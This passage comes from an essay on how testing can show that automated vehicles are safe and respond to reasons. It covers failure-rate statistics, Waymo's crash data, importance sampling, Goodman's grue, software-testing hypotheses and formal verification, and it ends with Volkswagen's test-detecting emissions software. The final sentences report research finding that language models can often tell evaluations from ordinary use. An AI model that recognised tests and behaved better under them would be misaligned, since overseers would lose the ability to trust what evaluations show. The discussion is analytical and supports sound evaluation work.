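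Even if testers had such a list, everyone accepted it, and the car passed a paired test for every entry, they still wouldn't know how likely the car is to fail. Zhao and colleagues stress that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures only which parts of the input space the tests have reached. It counts a situation the car meets every day the same as one it meets once in ten years, and one pass in each doesn't show how often the car would fail there.

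## From failure-free tests to a failure rate

Unlike coverage, the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) takes account of how often each situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$\theta = \int_D I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where $D$ is the set of all concrete scenarios in the ODD and $Op(x)$ is the operational distribution. $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in scenario $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, so each failure counts in proportion to how often its scenario occurs.

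Testers can also calculate the pfs one logical scenario at a time. If scenario type $i$ makes up a share $Op_i$ of all scenarios and the car fails in a share $\theta_i$ of the scenarios of that type, then $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i$. Suppose cyclists pull out in front of the car in one scenario in 1,000, and the car fails in 2% of these. That contributes 20 failures per million scenarios. If the car fails in 0.001% of all other scenarios, that adds about 10 more, and the pfs is about 30 in a million.

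### The bound from a run without failures

Suppose testers draw $n$ scenarios at random from the operational distribution, each independently of the others, and the car fails in none. If its pfs were $\theta$, the probability of this would be $(1-\theta)^n$. Testers can reject any value of $\theta$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the solution of $(1-\theta)^n = 0.05$, which is

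$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 scenarios without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the pfs is at most one in 1,000. This means that a car with a higher pfs would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular car meets the bound may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what testers knew about the car beforehand.

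Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to miles. In 2013, traffic killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developers would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

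This is the most favourable case. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. That means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more common outcomes takes much less driving. Police and other records gave a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse than that.

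The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and independent failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions. Strictly, testers should restart the count at every update, so a developer who updates every month will never drive 275 million miles with one version.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

By late 2026, Waymo had published results for 271.3 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta through June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently analysed an earlier 50 million of these miles. The table gives both sets of results.

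| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury, per million miles (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, whole period (Waymo's figures) | 15 | 404 expected | 96% fewer |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police, per million miles (IIHS's figures) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they don't settle the question about deaths, because the bound applies only if nobody died. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over the same distance, and none about 5% of the time by chance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

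The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three crashes, the true rate could be higher, but its 95% upper bound is about eight crashes over this distance, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference from 58.

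A mistake in the human benchmark could explain part of the reduction. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports in the counties where it operates and adjusts it for the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark also leaves out freeways and describes average drivers in average cars, including drunk drivers and cars without automatic emergency braking.

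IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that its researchers judged only 22% of 736 recorded crashes of automated cars, from Waymo and other companies, serious enough that a human driver would normally have reported them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. The result broadly supports Waymo's own, although Clubic notes that in Austin the taxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

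So the published mileage supports the claim that, on city streets in five areas, Waymo's taxis have had a far lower rate of injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That rate combines several years of software, so a fault in one version could be hard to see. It also combines very different situations. In the results up to March 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it.

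### Getting by with fewer trials

Random sampling is slow because most scenarios are uneventful. In *importance sampling*, testers draw scenarios from a different distribution $q$ that contains more dangerous ones, and then correct for having done so:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } q.$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If a scenario is 1,000 times more common in the tests than on the road, a failure in it gets a weight of 1/1,000. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing in the tests.

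Suppose a cyclist pulls out in one scenario in 10,000, and the car fails in one in 50 of those scenarios and in no others. The pfs is then two in a million. Random sampling would take about 50 million scenarios to produce 100 failures. If testers stage the cyclist in half of their tests, 10,000 tests produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 10{,}000$, again two in a million, with one 5,000th as many tests.

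The method works this well only if testers know where the danger is. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that makes it fail in one ordinary scenario in 100,000. The true pfs is now 12 in a million. Only 5,000 of the tests are ordinary scenarios, so there is a 95% chance that none of them reveals the fault. The testers would then report two in a million, with a standard error of about 10%, and nothing in their data would suggest that the figure was six times too low. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that underestimates of this kind are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

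Their own method trains a neural network on a first batch of labelled scenarios to separate dangerous ones from safe ones, looks for the most likely scenarios in each part of the dangerous region, and samples around those. It needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to estimate a failure rate to within 10%, and more than 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier that rarely failed. These savings assume that testers know the natural distribution, which Arief and colleagues model as a bell curve in many dimensions.

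In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments. Because critical moments are rare, they removed uneventful driving from the training data so that the program controlling these vehicles could learn from the rest. They weighted each crash by how likely the manoeuvres were in natural driving, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than random testing. The simulated vehicles resemble the opponents in a falsification search, but weighting the crashes they cause gives an estimated crash rate.

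*Conservative Bayesian inference* also reduces the number of trials needed, by using what engineers knew before the test. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative version, engineers state only the part they can defend, consider every distribution that fits it, and report the least favourable result.

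Suppose that after design reviews and simulation, engineers are 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate $\lambda$. They say nothing about how the remaining 10% is spread. The least favourable distribution then puts the 90% exactly at $\lambda/10$ and the other 10% just above $\lambda$. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the car does no worse than people is

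$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-\lambda n/10}}{0.9\,e^{-\lambda n/10} + 0.1\,e^{-\lambda n}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this reaches 95% confidence after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers had been only 50% sure, they would have needed 300 million. Most of the saving comes from the engineers being 90% sure at the start, and a regulator would want to know how they arrived at that figure. Zhao and colleagues say that finding suitable prior knowledge for automated vehicles, and expressing it as beliefs about the pfs, remains an open problem.

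Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to reduce road testing. They found that every one had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Random miles or chosen scenarios

Developers also test to find faults and repair them. Choosing difficult scenarios looks like the obvious way to do this, but Zhao and colleagues show that random driving sometimes leaves a safer car. They adapt a model from software testing in which all of a car's failures come from one *failure region*, a set of scenarios in which the same fault appears. If a test hits the region, engineers repair the fault completely and introduce no new one. If every test misses it, the pfs stays at its original value $q$. After $t$ random scenarios, the expected pfs is

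$$q(1-q)^t.$$

In scenario-based testing, testers run $t_i$ tests in each logical scenario $i$, and each test has a probability $d_i$ of hitting the failure region. The expected pfs is then

$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

If the fault is equally easy to find in every logical scenario, scenario-based testing does better than random testing exactly when its chance of finding the fault per test is greater than $q$. Now suppose the fault occurs in only one logical scenario. The car fails in one random scenario in 100,000, and testers can run 100,000 tests. They either draw them all at random or divide them equally among 100 logical scenarios, 1,000 in each.

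| Where the fault is | Share of that scenario's tests that reveal it | Chance that random testing finds it | Chance that scenario-based testing finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a logical scenario that makes up 0.1% of traffic | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| In a logical scenario that makes up 20% of traffic | 0.005% | 63% | 5% |

Scenario-based testing does better in the first row because it runs 1,000 tests of a situation that random driving would meet about 100 times. It does worse in the second because random driving would meet the situation 20,000 times. The two methods are equal when the logical scenario makes up 1% of traffic, which is its share of the tests. One sentence in the paper reverses the second result, but the algebra clearly supports the version given here.

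The model assumes that testers do no better than random selection when they pick scenarios within each type. A falsification search that homed in on the fault would do better, but it might use up its tests on faults that hardly matter on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams's study of large IBM software systems, which found that more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of these may improve safety less than repairing a few faults that appear every five years.

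The number of copies in use also matters. Waymo has more than 4,000 taxis, so a fault that one car would show once in 5,000 years of driving would appear somewhere in the fleet about every 15 months. A developer who wants to show that a car responds to reasons can't dismiss a fault just because it rarely appears, since the situation that triggers it may be the only one in which a particular reason is present.

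### Why a low rate is not responsiveness

Suppose a certain reason to stop arises in one scenario in 10 million, and the car always ignores it. The car never fails otherwise. Testers draw 3 million random scenarios, and the probability that they see no failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74.$$

So there is a 74% chance that the car passes. The testers would then claim that its pfs is at most one in a million, and they would be right, since the true value is a tenth of that. But the car doesn't respond to that reason at all. To have a 95% chance of meeting the reason at least once, the testers would need 30 million scenarios.

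The formula for the pfs explains how both can be true. With $R$ for the presence of the reason and $F$ for a failure,

$$\theta = \Pr(R)\,\Pr(F \mid R) + \Pr(\neg R)\,\Pr(F \mid \neg R).$$

The first conditional of the tracking condition is about what happens when the reason is present, so the closest quantity is $\Pr(F \mid R)$, which is 1 for this car. The pfs multiplies that 1 by one in 10 million.

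Suppose a second car's software recognises every reason that its testers can think of, but its brakes or sensors fail at random in one of every 200 encounters with a reason to stop, whatever the reason. If one scenario in ten contains a reason to stop, its pfs is one in 2,000, and it would fail about 1,500 times in 3 million scenarios. It would be worse to ride in than the first car, and nobody should license it. But it has the understandable pattern of recognition that Fischer and Ravizza's regular receptivity requires, and it reacts to each reason 99.5% of the time.

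For most decisions about public safety, the rate matters more. A regulator who had to choose between these two cars should choose the first. Still, what the rate leaves out matters for two practical reasons.

The rate holds only for the operational distribution that produced it. If the first car moves to a city where the reason it ignores arises once in 10,000 scenarios, its pfs rises a thousandfold with no change to the software. The developer could have predicted this from knowing that the car ignored the reason, but not from its pfs alone.

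The other is that the operational distribution describes what the car meets. Suppose the neglected reason is a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet, so that the software expects her to move the other way. Such a person may appear in only one of every 10 million scenarios the fleet meets, but she encounters its cars every time she goes out, and they fail each time. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't mean that her own risk is low.

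The modal claim weights situations by how similar they are to the actual one, which can differ greatly from how often they occur. When a taxi drives along a road at three in the morning, a pedestrian stepping out of the doorway it is passing would be much more similar to its actual situation than rush hour, even though rush hour is much more common in its operational distribution. Similarity requires an overall judgement, so a similarity score cannot simply replace $Op(x)$ in the integral.

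Someone could also weight situations by what is at stake, much as engineers multiply the probability of a crash by its severity. A rare fatal failure would then count for more, but the weight would still depend on probability, so a sufficiently rare reason would still count for almost nothing.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, also find the failure rate insufficient, because it doesn't show which situations lead to failure. They try instead to map the region within which a system stays safe. Their program covers a candidate region with a grid, runs tests from randomly chosen grid points, removes the points that lead to trouble, and tests again. To claim with confidence $1-\beta$ that at most a share $\epsilon$ of the points lead out of the region, they need

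$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

runs without a failure. This is the same calculation as for random miles, but the share now refers to grid points instead of traffic, so a rare situation counts as much as a common one. The grid still contains only the quantities that the testers chose to measure.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign folded out. Children may be crossing the road, and the bus may hide them. Starting in late 2025, reports described Waymo taxis driving past buses stopped in this way. In November 2026, SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* noted that the company faced investigations into repeated school bus violations.

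These violations are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi meets a stopped school bus once in 100,000 miles, always drives past, and injures someone one time in 1,000. Over 271 million miles it would pass about 2,700 buses and injure people about three times. The injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and Waymo could still report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of the violations would not appear in the crash figures, because driving past a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has made a similar criticism of aggregate figures. According to Infobae, he argues that safety dashboards can work as public relations material that plays down edge cases and minor incidents.

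A taxi rarely meets a stopped school bus, and never does at night or in the school holidays. Miles driven at those times lower the statistical bound on the failure rate but provide no evidence about how the taxi responds to stopped buses. Yet meeting a stopped bus is very similar to ordinary driving. Whenever a taxi passes a school bus whose lights are off, the bus driver could have switched them on a few seconds earlier. That is one of the first alternatives to consider when we ask whether the taxi was responsive to the safety of schoolchildren at that moment.

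Repeated violations don't show how often the taxis fail to stop. To find that out, an investigator would need to know how many stopped buses the taxis met, including those they stopped for.

Testers can measure this directly by sampling only scenarios that contain the reason. If they stage 300 encounters with stopped buses, varying the road, lighting and approach as they vary in real traffic, and the taxi stops every time, the $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on $\Pr(F \mid R)$. This tests the taxi's response to the reason far better than millions of random miles would. Testers would also need matching runs in which the same bus stands at the kerb with its lights off, to check that the taxi responds to the signal rather than just to the bus.

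Two Waymo recalls in November 2026 involved other rare reasons. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filings, which covered 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. These incidents would therefore add nothing to a crash rate, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and suspended them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere.

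The other recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled the taxi to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors, the junction looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The officer's instruction was still a reason to wait, but the taxi acted as though it no longer applied. If testers had staged the same encounter and ended the run as soon as the taxi stopped, they would have recorded a pass.

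## Why results should hold for cases that were never tested

Even if testers had let the run with the police officer continue and the taxi had kept waiting, they would have learned about one officer at one junction. To conclude that the taxi would also wait for other officers elsewhere, they need an argument of this form:

1. The system passed these tests.
2. The mechanism in use is the one that passed them.
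3. Each untested case resembles some tested case in the respects that matter.
4. So the system would respond in the untested cases too.

Test records can establish only the first line. Call the second line the *same-mechanism premise* and the third the *resemblance premise*.

If testers choose cases at random, the laws of probability let them estimate the failure rate among untested cases without assuming the resemblance premise. But they still need that premise to conclude anything about a particular untested case, such as the school bus at one stop.

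### Memorised tests and grue emeralds

Suppose testers publish 300 encounters with stopped school buses. A developer could store the sensor readings from each encounter in a table and program the car to stop when its readings match an entry and to drive past all other stopped school buses. The car would pass all 300 tests. Adding tests wouldn't help in principle, because a developer could build such a table for any finite set of tests.

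In practice, testers can expose the table with a single new encounter. Fixed lists of concrete scenarios are much weaker tests, and Weng and colleagues warn that they become "hackable" when every new version of the software is tested on the same ones. Even without cheating, engineers who keep repairing the software until it passes a fixed list may end up with something close to the table.

New tests don't remove the underlying problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated with his invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two predict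 different colours for an emerald first examined after $t$.

The rival hypothesis about the taxi is that it stops for every bus in a test and drives past all buses outside tests. Every test the taxi passes fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that the taxi always stops. Goodman showed that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green".

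Goodman also linked the puzzle to claims about what would have happened. If every man in a room is a third son, it doesn't follow that another man would be one if he walked in. But if every piece of copper conducts electricity, the metal in my hand would conduct it if it were copper. The tracking condition consists of claims like the one about copper, and 300 passes could be an accident, like the third sons in the room. Goodman answered that people rightly prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions, which makes it better *entrenched*. Entrenchment helps less with driving software, because people have long experience of drivers who stop for buses in general but much less of neural networks, which may sort scenes by features that nobody has a word for.

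*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Jared Warren, dialectica, 2021) gives a more useful answer. An emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. A defender of "grue" can insist that the emerald would have been blue, and so still grue. Warren replies that this is a disagreement about the world, and that our whole theory of nature counts against the defender, since nothing in physics or chemistry makes a stone's colour depend on whether anyone has looked at it. The reason to think the emerald would still have been green therefore comes from that theory and not from the list of green emeralds.

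For software, the background theory is an account of how the particular system works. This theory may give us less reason than we have with emeralds to expect untested cases to match tested ones, because engineers can write a program that detects when it is being tested.

### Continuity

The simplest background claim is that small changes in a scenario produce small changes in the result. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 2 metres to spare beyond the required distance, and that changing the cyclist's speed by 1 metre per second changes this margin by at most 5 metres. The car must then also pass at any speed within 0.4 metres per second of the tested one, because a change that small can use up at most the 2 metres. In general, if

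$$|\rho(x) - \rho(x')| \le L\,|x - x'|,$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the margin in scenario $x$ and $L$ is the largest rate of change, a pass in $x$ guarantees a pass in every $x'$ within $\rho(x)/L$ of it.

Each such test covers a band 0.8 metres per second wide, so 25 tests cover a range of 20 metres per second, provided that each has a margin of at least 2 metres. This proves the result for every untested speed in the range, but the number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. Six parameters like this one need $25^6$ tests, or about 244 million. At one test per second they would take nearly eight years, although a thousand simulators running in parallel could finish in three days. Even this figure assumes that changing all six parameters together reduces the margin by no more than changing one. If each can reduce it by 5 metres per unit and the reductions add up, testers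 need 150 values per parameter and about 11 trillion tests.

Testers also have to know $L$, and they can get it wrong, as with the car that brakes late for some cyclists. Under the earlier braking formula, the margin changes by at most 2.5 metres for each metre per second of change in the cyclist's speed. With a gap of 14.4 metres and a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second, the margin is 3.1 metres, so the car should also pass at any cyclist speed within 1.2 metres per second of that. But it hits a cyclist riding at 6.4 metres per second, because the software takes an extra second to respond at that speed and the bound accounts only for braking. Testers who estimated $L$ from runs at 5, 6, 7 and 8 metres per second would have missed this delay.

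Weng and colleagues rely on a safer assumption, that the positions and speeds in a scenario change by no more than a fixed amount in one time step. Physics supports this, since a car travelling at 14 metres per second moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. The assumption lets them concentrate on states near the edge of the safe region, because a car can't leave the region without passing through them. But it limits only how far one run can move in a time step, so two runs that start almost identically can still end very differently. Their guarantee therefore covers the grid points from which runs start, and it extends to the cases in between only as the grid becomes finer.

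Good driving sometimes requires an abrupt change in response to a small change in the situation. Suppose a branch lies in the road and the car is too close to stop. The car should pass on the right if the branch is on the left side of the lane, and on the left if it is on the right. As testers move the branch across the lane in small steps, the car's path has to switch sides somewhere. If the path changed only gradually, the car would drive straight over the branch for some position of the branch.

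The choice between braking and swerving creates the same kind of break. If the car brakes at 12 metres per second and swerves at 12.1, its margin when braking gives no information about a motorcycle in the lane it would swerve into. Responding to a reason often requires such a break too, as when a car overtakes if an oncoming van is 6.1 seconds away and stays behind if it is 5.9. Testers can split the range where the decision changes and bound each side separately, but they first have to find that point from the planner's code or from many closely spaced runs.

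Learned perception is harder because nobody knows where its output changes abruptly. Researchers have known for more than a decade that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a neural network gives it. Even if the network's internal calculations are continuous, they can change so steeply that a bound on their rate of change is useless. If the margin could change by 500 metres for each metre per second of speed, a test with a 2-metre margin would cover only speeds within 0.004 metres per second of the one tested, and covering that one parameter would take 2,500 tests.

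### Hypotheses that software testers write down

Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software, and some of them have worked out how to state their assumptions exactly. According to Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, anyone who tests a property $P$ with a finite set of tests $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ assumes at least

$$P(\tau_1) \wedge P(\tau_2) \wedge \dots \wedge P(\tau_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\; P(x).$$

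Testers usually don't state the assumption that lets them extend their results to untested cases. Bernot and colleagues want them to state it first, break it into simpler assumptions, and then choose tests to match. Stronger assumptions require fewer tests. Someone who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while someone who assumes almost nothing needs every possible test, usually infinitely many. If a program passes all the chosen tests but turns out to be wrong, it must have violated one of the stated assumptions, as long as the pass criterion was sound.

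Two kinds of assumption do most of the work. A *uniformity hypothesis* is the claim that if the program handles one case in a set $D$ correctly, it handles all of them correctly:

$$P(v_0) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall v \in D\; P(v) \qquad \text{for every } v_0 \in D.$$

Testers who run one scenario per cell of a grid assume that each result holds for the rest of its cell. Waymo's engineers make the same kind of assumption when they treat a two-lane road and a five-lane road as equivalent. Zhao and colleagues describe scenario-based testing in general as a form of partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into parts and pick a few examples from each.

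A *regularity hypothesis* concerns size. If the program handles every case up to size $k$, it handles larger ones too:

$$\big(\forall t\;\; |t| \le k \Rightarrow P(t)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall t\; P(t).$$

For a car, $|t|$ could be the number of pedestrians in view. Testers might run scenes with up to 20 pedestrians and assume that the car can also handle 80. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, warn that choosing the limit often requires knowledge of the code. If the software stores detected objects in a list with room for 64, tests with 20 pedestrians won't reveal what happens when it detects a 65th object.

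Bernot and colleagues admit that a uniformity hypothesis over a large set may look unreasonable, so they make it more plausible by splitting the set according to the specification. Their example is a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in order, which is true if the first number is no larger than the second and the rest of the list is in order. A careless tester might try only (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6). In both lists the first number is too large and the rest is in order, which is only one of four possible combinations. Testing each combination separately requires assuming uniformity only within each one, which is a weaker assumption. Gaudel and Le Gall report that one or two rounds of splitting are usually enough for what test engineers regard as good coverage.

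The method adapts well to reasons. If the rule is to stay behind a cyclist when the line is solid or a van is near, the specification yields four sets of situations, and the same reasons apply throughout each set. A uniformity hypothesis for one of these sets is a precise form of the resemblance premise. But the hypothesis is about the program, and the sets come from the specification. The program may group situations differently. For example, the faulty software distinguishes a cyclist riding at 6.4 metres per second from one riding at 6, although no rule of the road does.

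Bernot and colleagues give an example of a fault that a reasonable test misses for this reason. A *stack* is a store from which the last item added is the first removed. Their faulty program normally returns the top item, but if exactly one item has been added since the last removal, it returns the number of items in the stack instead.

If a tester adds a 1 to one stack, and adds a 1 and a 2 to another and then removes the 2, the two stacks should be identical. The usual check compares their heights and then reads and removes the items one by one. It finds no difference here because it never adds an item, which is what triggers the fault. If the tester adds a 0 to each stack, the program reports 0 as the top item of the first and 2 as the top item of the second. Bernot and colleagues point out that the usual check is adequate only for something that already behaves more or less like a stack,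 which is what the testers were trying to establish. They add that anyone who tested with knowledge of the code would find the fault.

Driving software also has a memory. A car might yield to one pedestrian and then ignore anyone who steps out in the next three seconds, because it is still tracking the first. Tests with one pedestrian per run would never reveal this, however many streets and speeds they covered. One of Gaudel and Le Gall's minimum assumptions is therefore that a result does not depend on any internal state that the specification leaves out.

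### Proofs about every state in a set

Engineers can sometimes replace such assumptions with a mathematical proof. In *formal verification*, they describe the system with equations or logic and prove that no state in a given set leads to a violation. The braking example is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a car closes on a cyclist at 7 to 9 metres per second, starts braking within half a second, and slows by at least 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs rises with the closing speed and the response time and falls with harder braking, so it is greatest at 9 metres per second, with a half-second response and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The earlier calculation used these values and gave 11.25 metres. If the gap is at least 13.25 metres, the car therefore stays at least 2 metres clear for every combination of values in those ranges, including the infinitely many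 that will never be tested.

When the faulty car hits the cyclist, it meets every condition except the one about response time. The proof is valid, but it applies to a model of the car in which the software always responds in half a second. Engineers usually also have to model the brakes, the road surface and the behaviour of other road users, and each model is a further assumption that only tests or measurements can support.

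A proof is still useful when its assumptions are doubtful, because it reduces what testers need to check. They can measure the car's response times to cyclists, mopeds and wheelchairs in all kinds of light, instead of checking whether it keeps its distance in every scenario. A single response slower than half a second means that the proof doesn't apply.

Proving that a system behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs is difficult for perception because the set is hard to describe. For small neural networks, programs can prove that the label stays the same if no pixel in a given photograph changes by more than a fixed amount. But testers want a guarantee that covers every pedestrian at dusk, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian at dusk. If engineers had one, they could use it in place of the network.

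### What the software represents

Testers can also support the resemblance premise by finding out which features of a scene the software uses. Suppose the planner in a modular system receives a position, a speed and a predicted path for each object, but never its colour. Then the colour of an oncoming van can't affect the planner unless it changes one of those inputs. Inspecting the interface between the modules gives stronger support for this uniformity hypothesis than a thousand runs with vans of different colours would.

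Testers who know how the system works internally can split the premise into two more manageable questions. They can ask whether every situation that contains the reason produces the same internal representation, such as "someone is about to enter the car's path", and whether that representation leads to the right action. With 10 kinds of road user and 10 traffic situations, trying every combination takes 100 tests. If testers know that the planner receives only the predicted path, they can test the path prediction for each kind of road user and, separately, the planner's reaction to such a path in each situation, which takes 20 tests.

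With an end-to-end model, engineers have to look for the representation inside the network. Once they have found an internal signal that indicates a pedestrian, they can check whether the driving depends on it by changing it while the network runs. If, in many scenes and with the camera images unchanged, the car slows whenever they switch the signal on and carries on when they switch it off, the signal influences the driving. That would be good evidence of a single route from reason to action, which Fischer and Ravizza's "all of a piece" claim also requires.

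It would not settle which people trigger the signal. The software in the earlier wheelchair example might brake perfectly for anyone it predicted would enter the road, and still predict that a woman who pushes herself backwards will move away from the road. Most of the remaining doubt concerns perception and prediction, so testers should use most of their runs to test those.

### Whether the mechanism on the road is the one that passed

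None of this would apply if the taxi on the road worked differently from the one tested. Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed, but no two runs involve exactly the same car, because brakes wear and lenses get dirty. So in practice, the same-mechanism premise is another claim of resemblance, namely that the differences between the tested car and the car in use don't affect how it responds to reasons.

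Software updates are the most obvious difference. Engineers usually repeat their old tests on each new version, which is called *regression testing*. Tests derived from a specification stay the same when the program changes, which Bernot and colleagues count as an advantage. Old tests can catch an update that breaks something they already cover, but not a new fault that affects only untested cases.

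Other engineers try to extrapolate across versions with *software reliability growth models*, which project the trend in failures as programmers find and repair faults. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have applied these models to records of how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars. They add that the models can't be trusted in advance and occasionally give seriously wrong predictions even for a system on which they generally do well. The models are especially unreliable for software that rarely fails, the kind developers want to put on the road.

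Hardware changes can alter the mechanism without a software update. If a knock against a kerb turns a camera by half a degree, an object 100 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position, so a cyclist at the edge of the road can appear to be in the lane. A replacement camera that records colours differently or produces sharper images gives the network inputs unlike those used to train and test it. Developers can reduce the problem by checking the sensors' alignment before each trip and repeating perception tests for each new type of camera.

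People may also be part of the mechanism. Some driverless services have remote staff whom a car can contact when its software is uncertain. If a car passed a test at a blocked junction because an operator told it which way to go, the result applies to the car and the operator together, and testers who want to rely on it must also hold fixed how quickly operators answer. An operator with five cars may reply in seconds, but replies may be much slower if a power cut turns off traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars request help at once. The tracking condition applies to the whole human-machine system, so a slow reply counts as a failure of that system even if the software requested help when it should have.

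### When a system behaves differently under test

In 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests. The software, used in its diesel cars, detected the laboratory procedure from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they supported no conclusion about emissions in ordinary driving.

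The cars were like grue emeralds in that they were clean when examined and dirty otherwise. Which premise failed depends on what counts as the mechanism. If it is the whole program, including the part that detects a test, then the tests examined the mechanism that drivers used, but the resemblance premise failed because being in a laboratory changed how it behaved. If it is only the controls active at the time, the tests examined one mechanism and drivers used another. Testers don't need to choose between these descriptions, since the inference fails on both.

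Driving software could do something similar without anyone intending it. Proving grounds have unusual markings and soft mannequins, and simulated camera images lack some of the noise in real ones. A network trained on data from both test settings and real roads may have learned to treat them differently. The same worry applies to language models. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use, though less reliably than people could.

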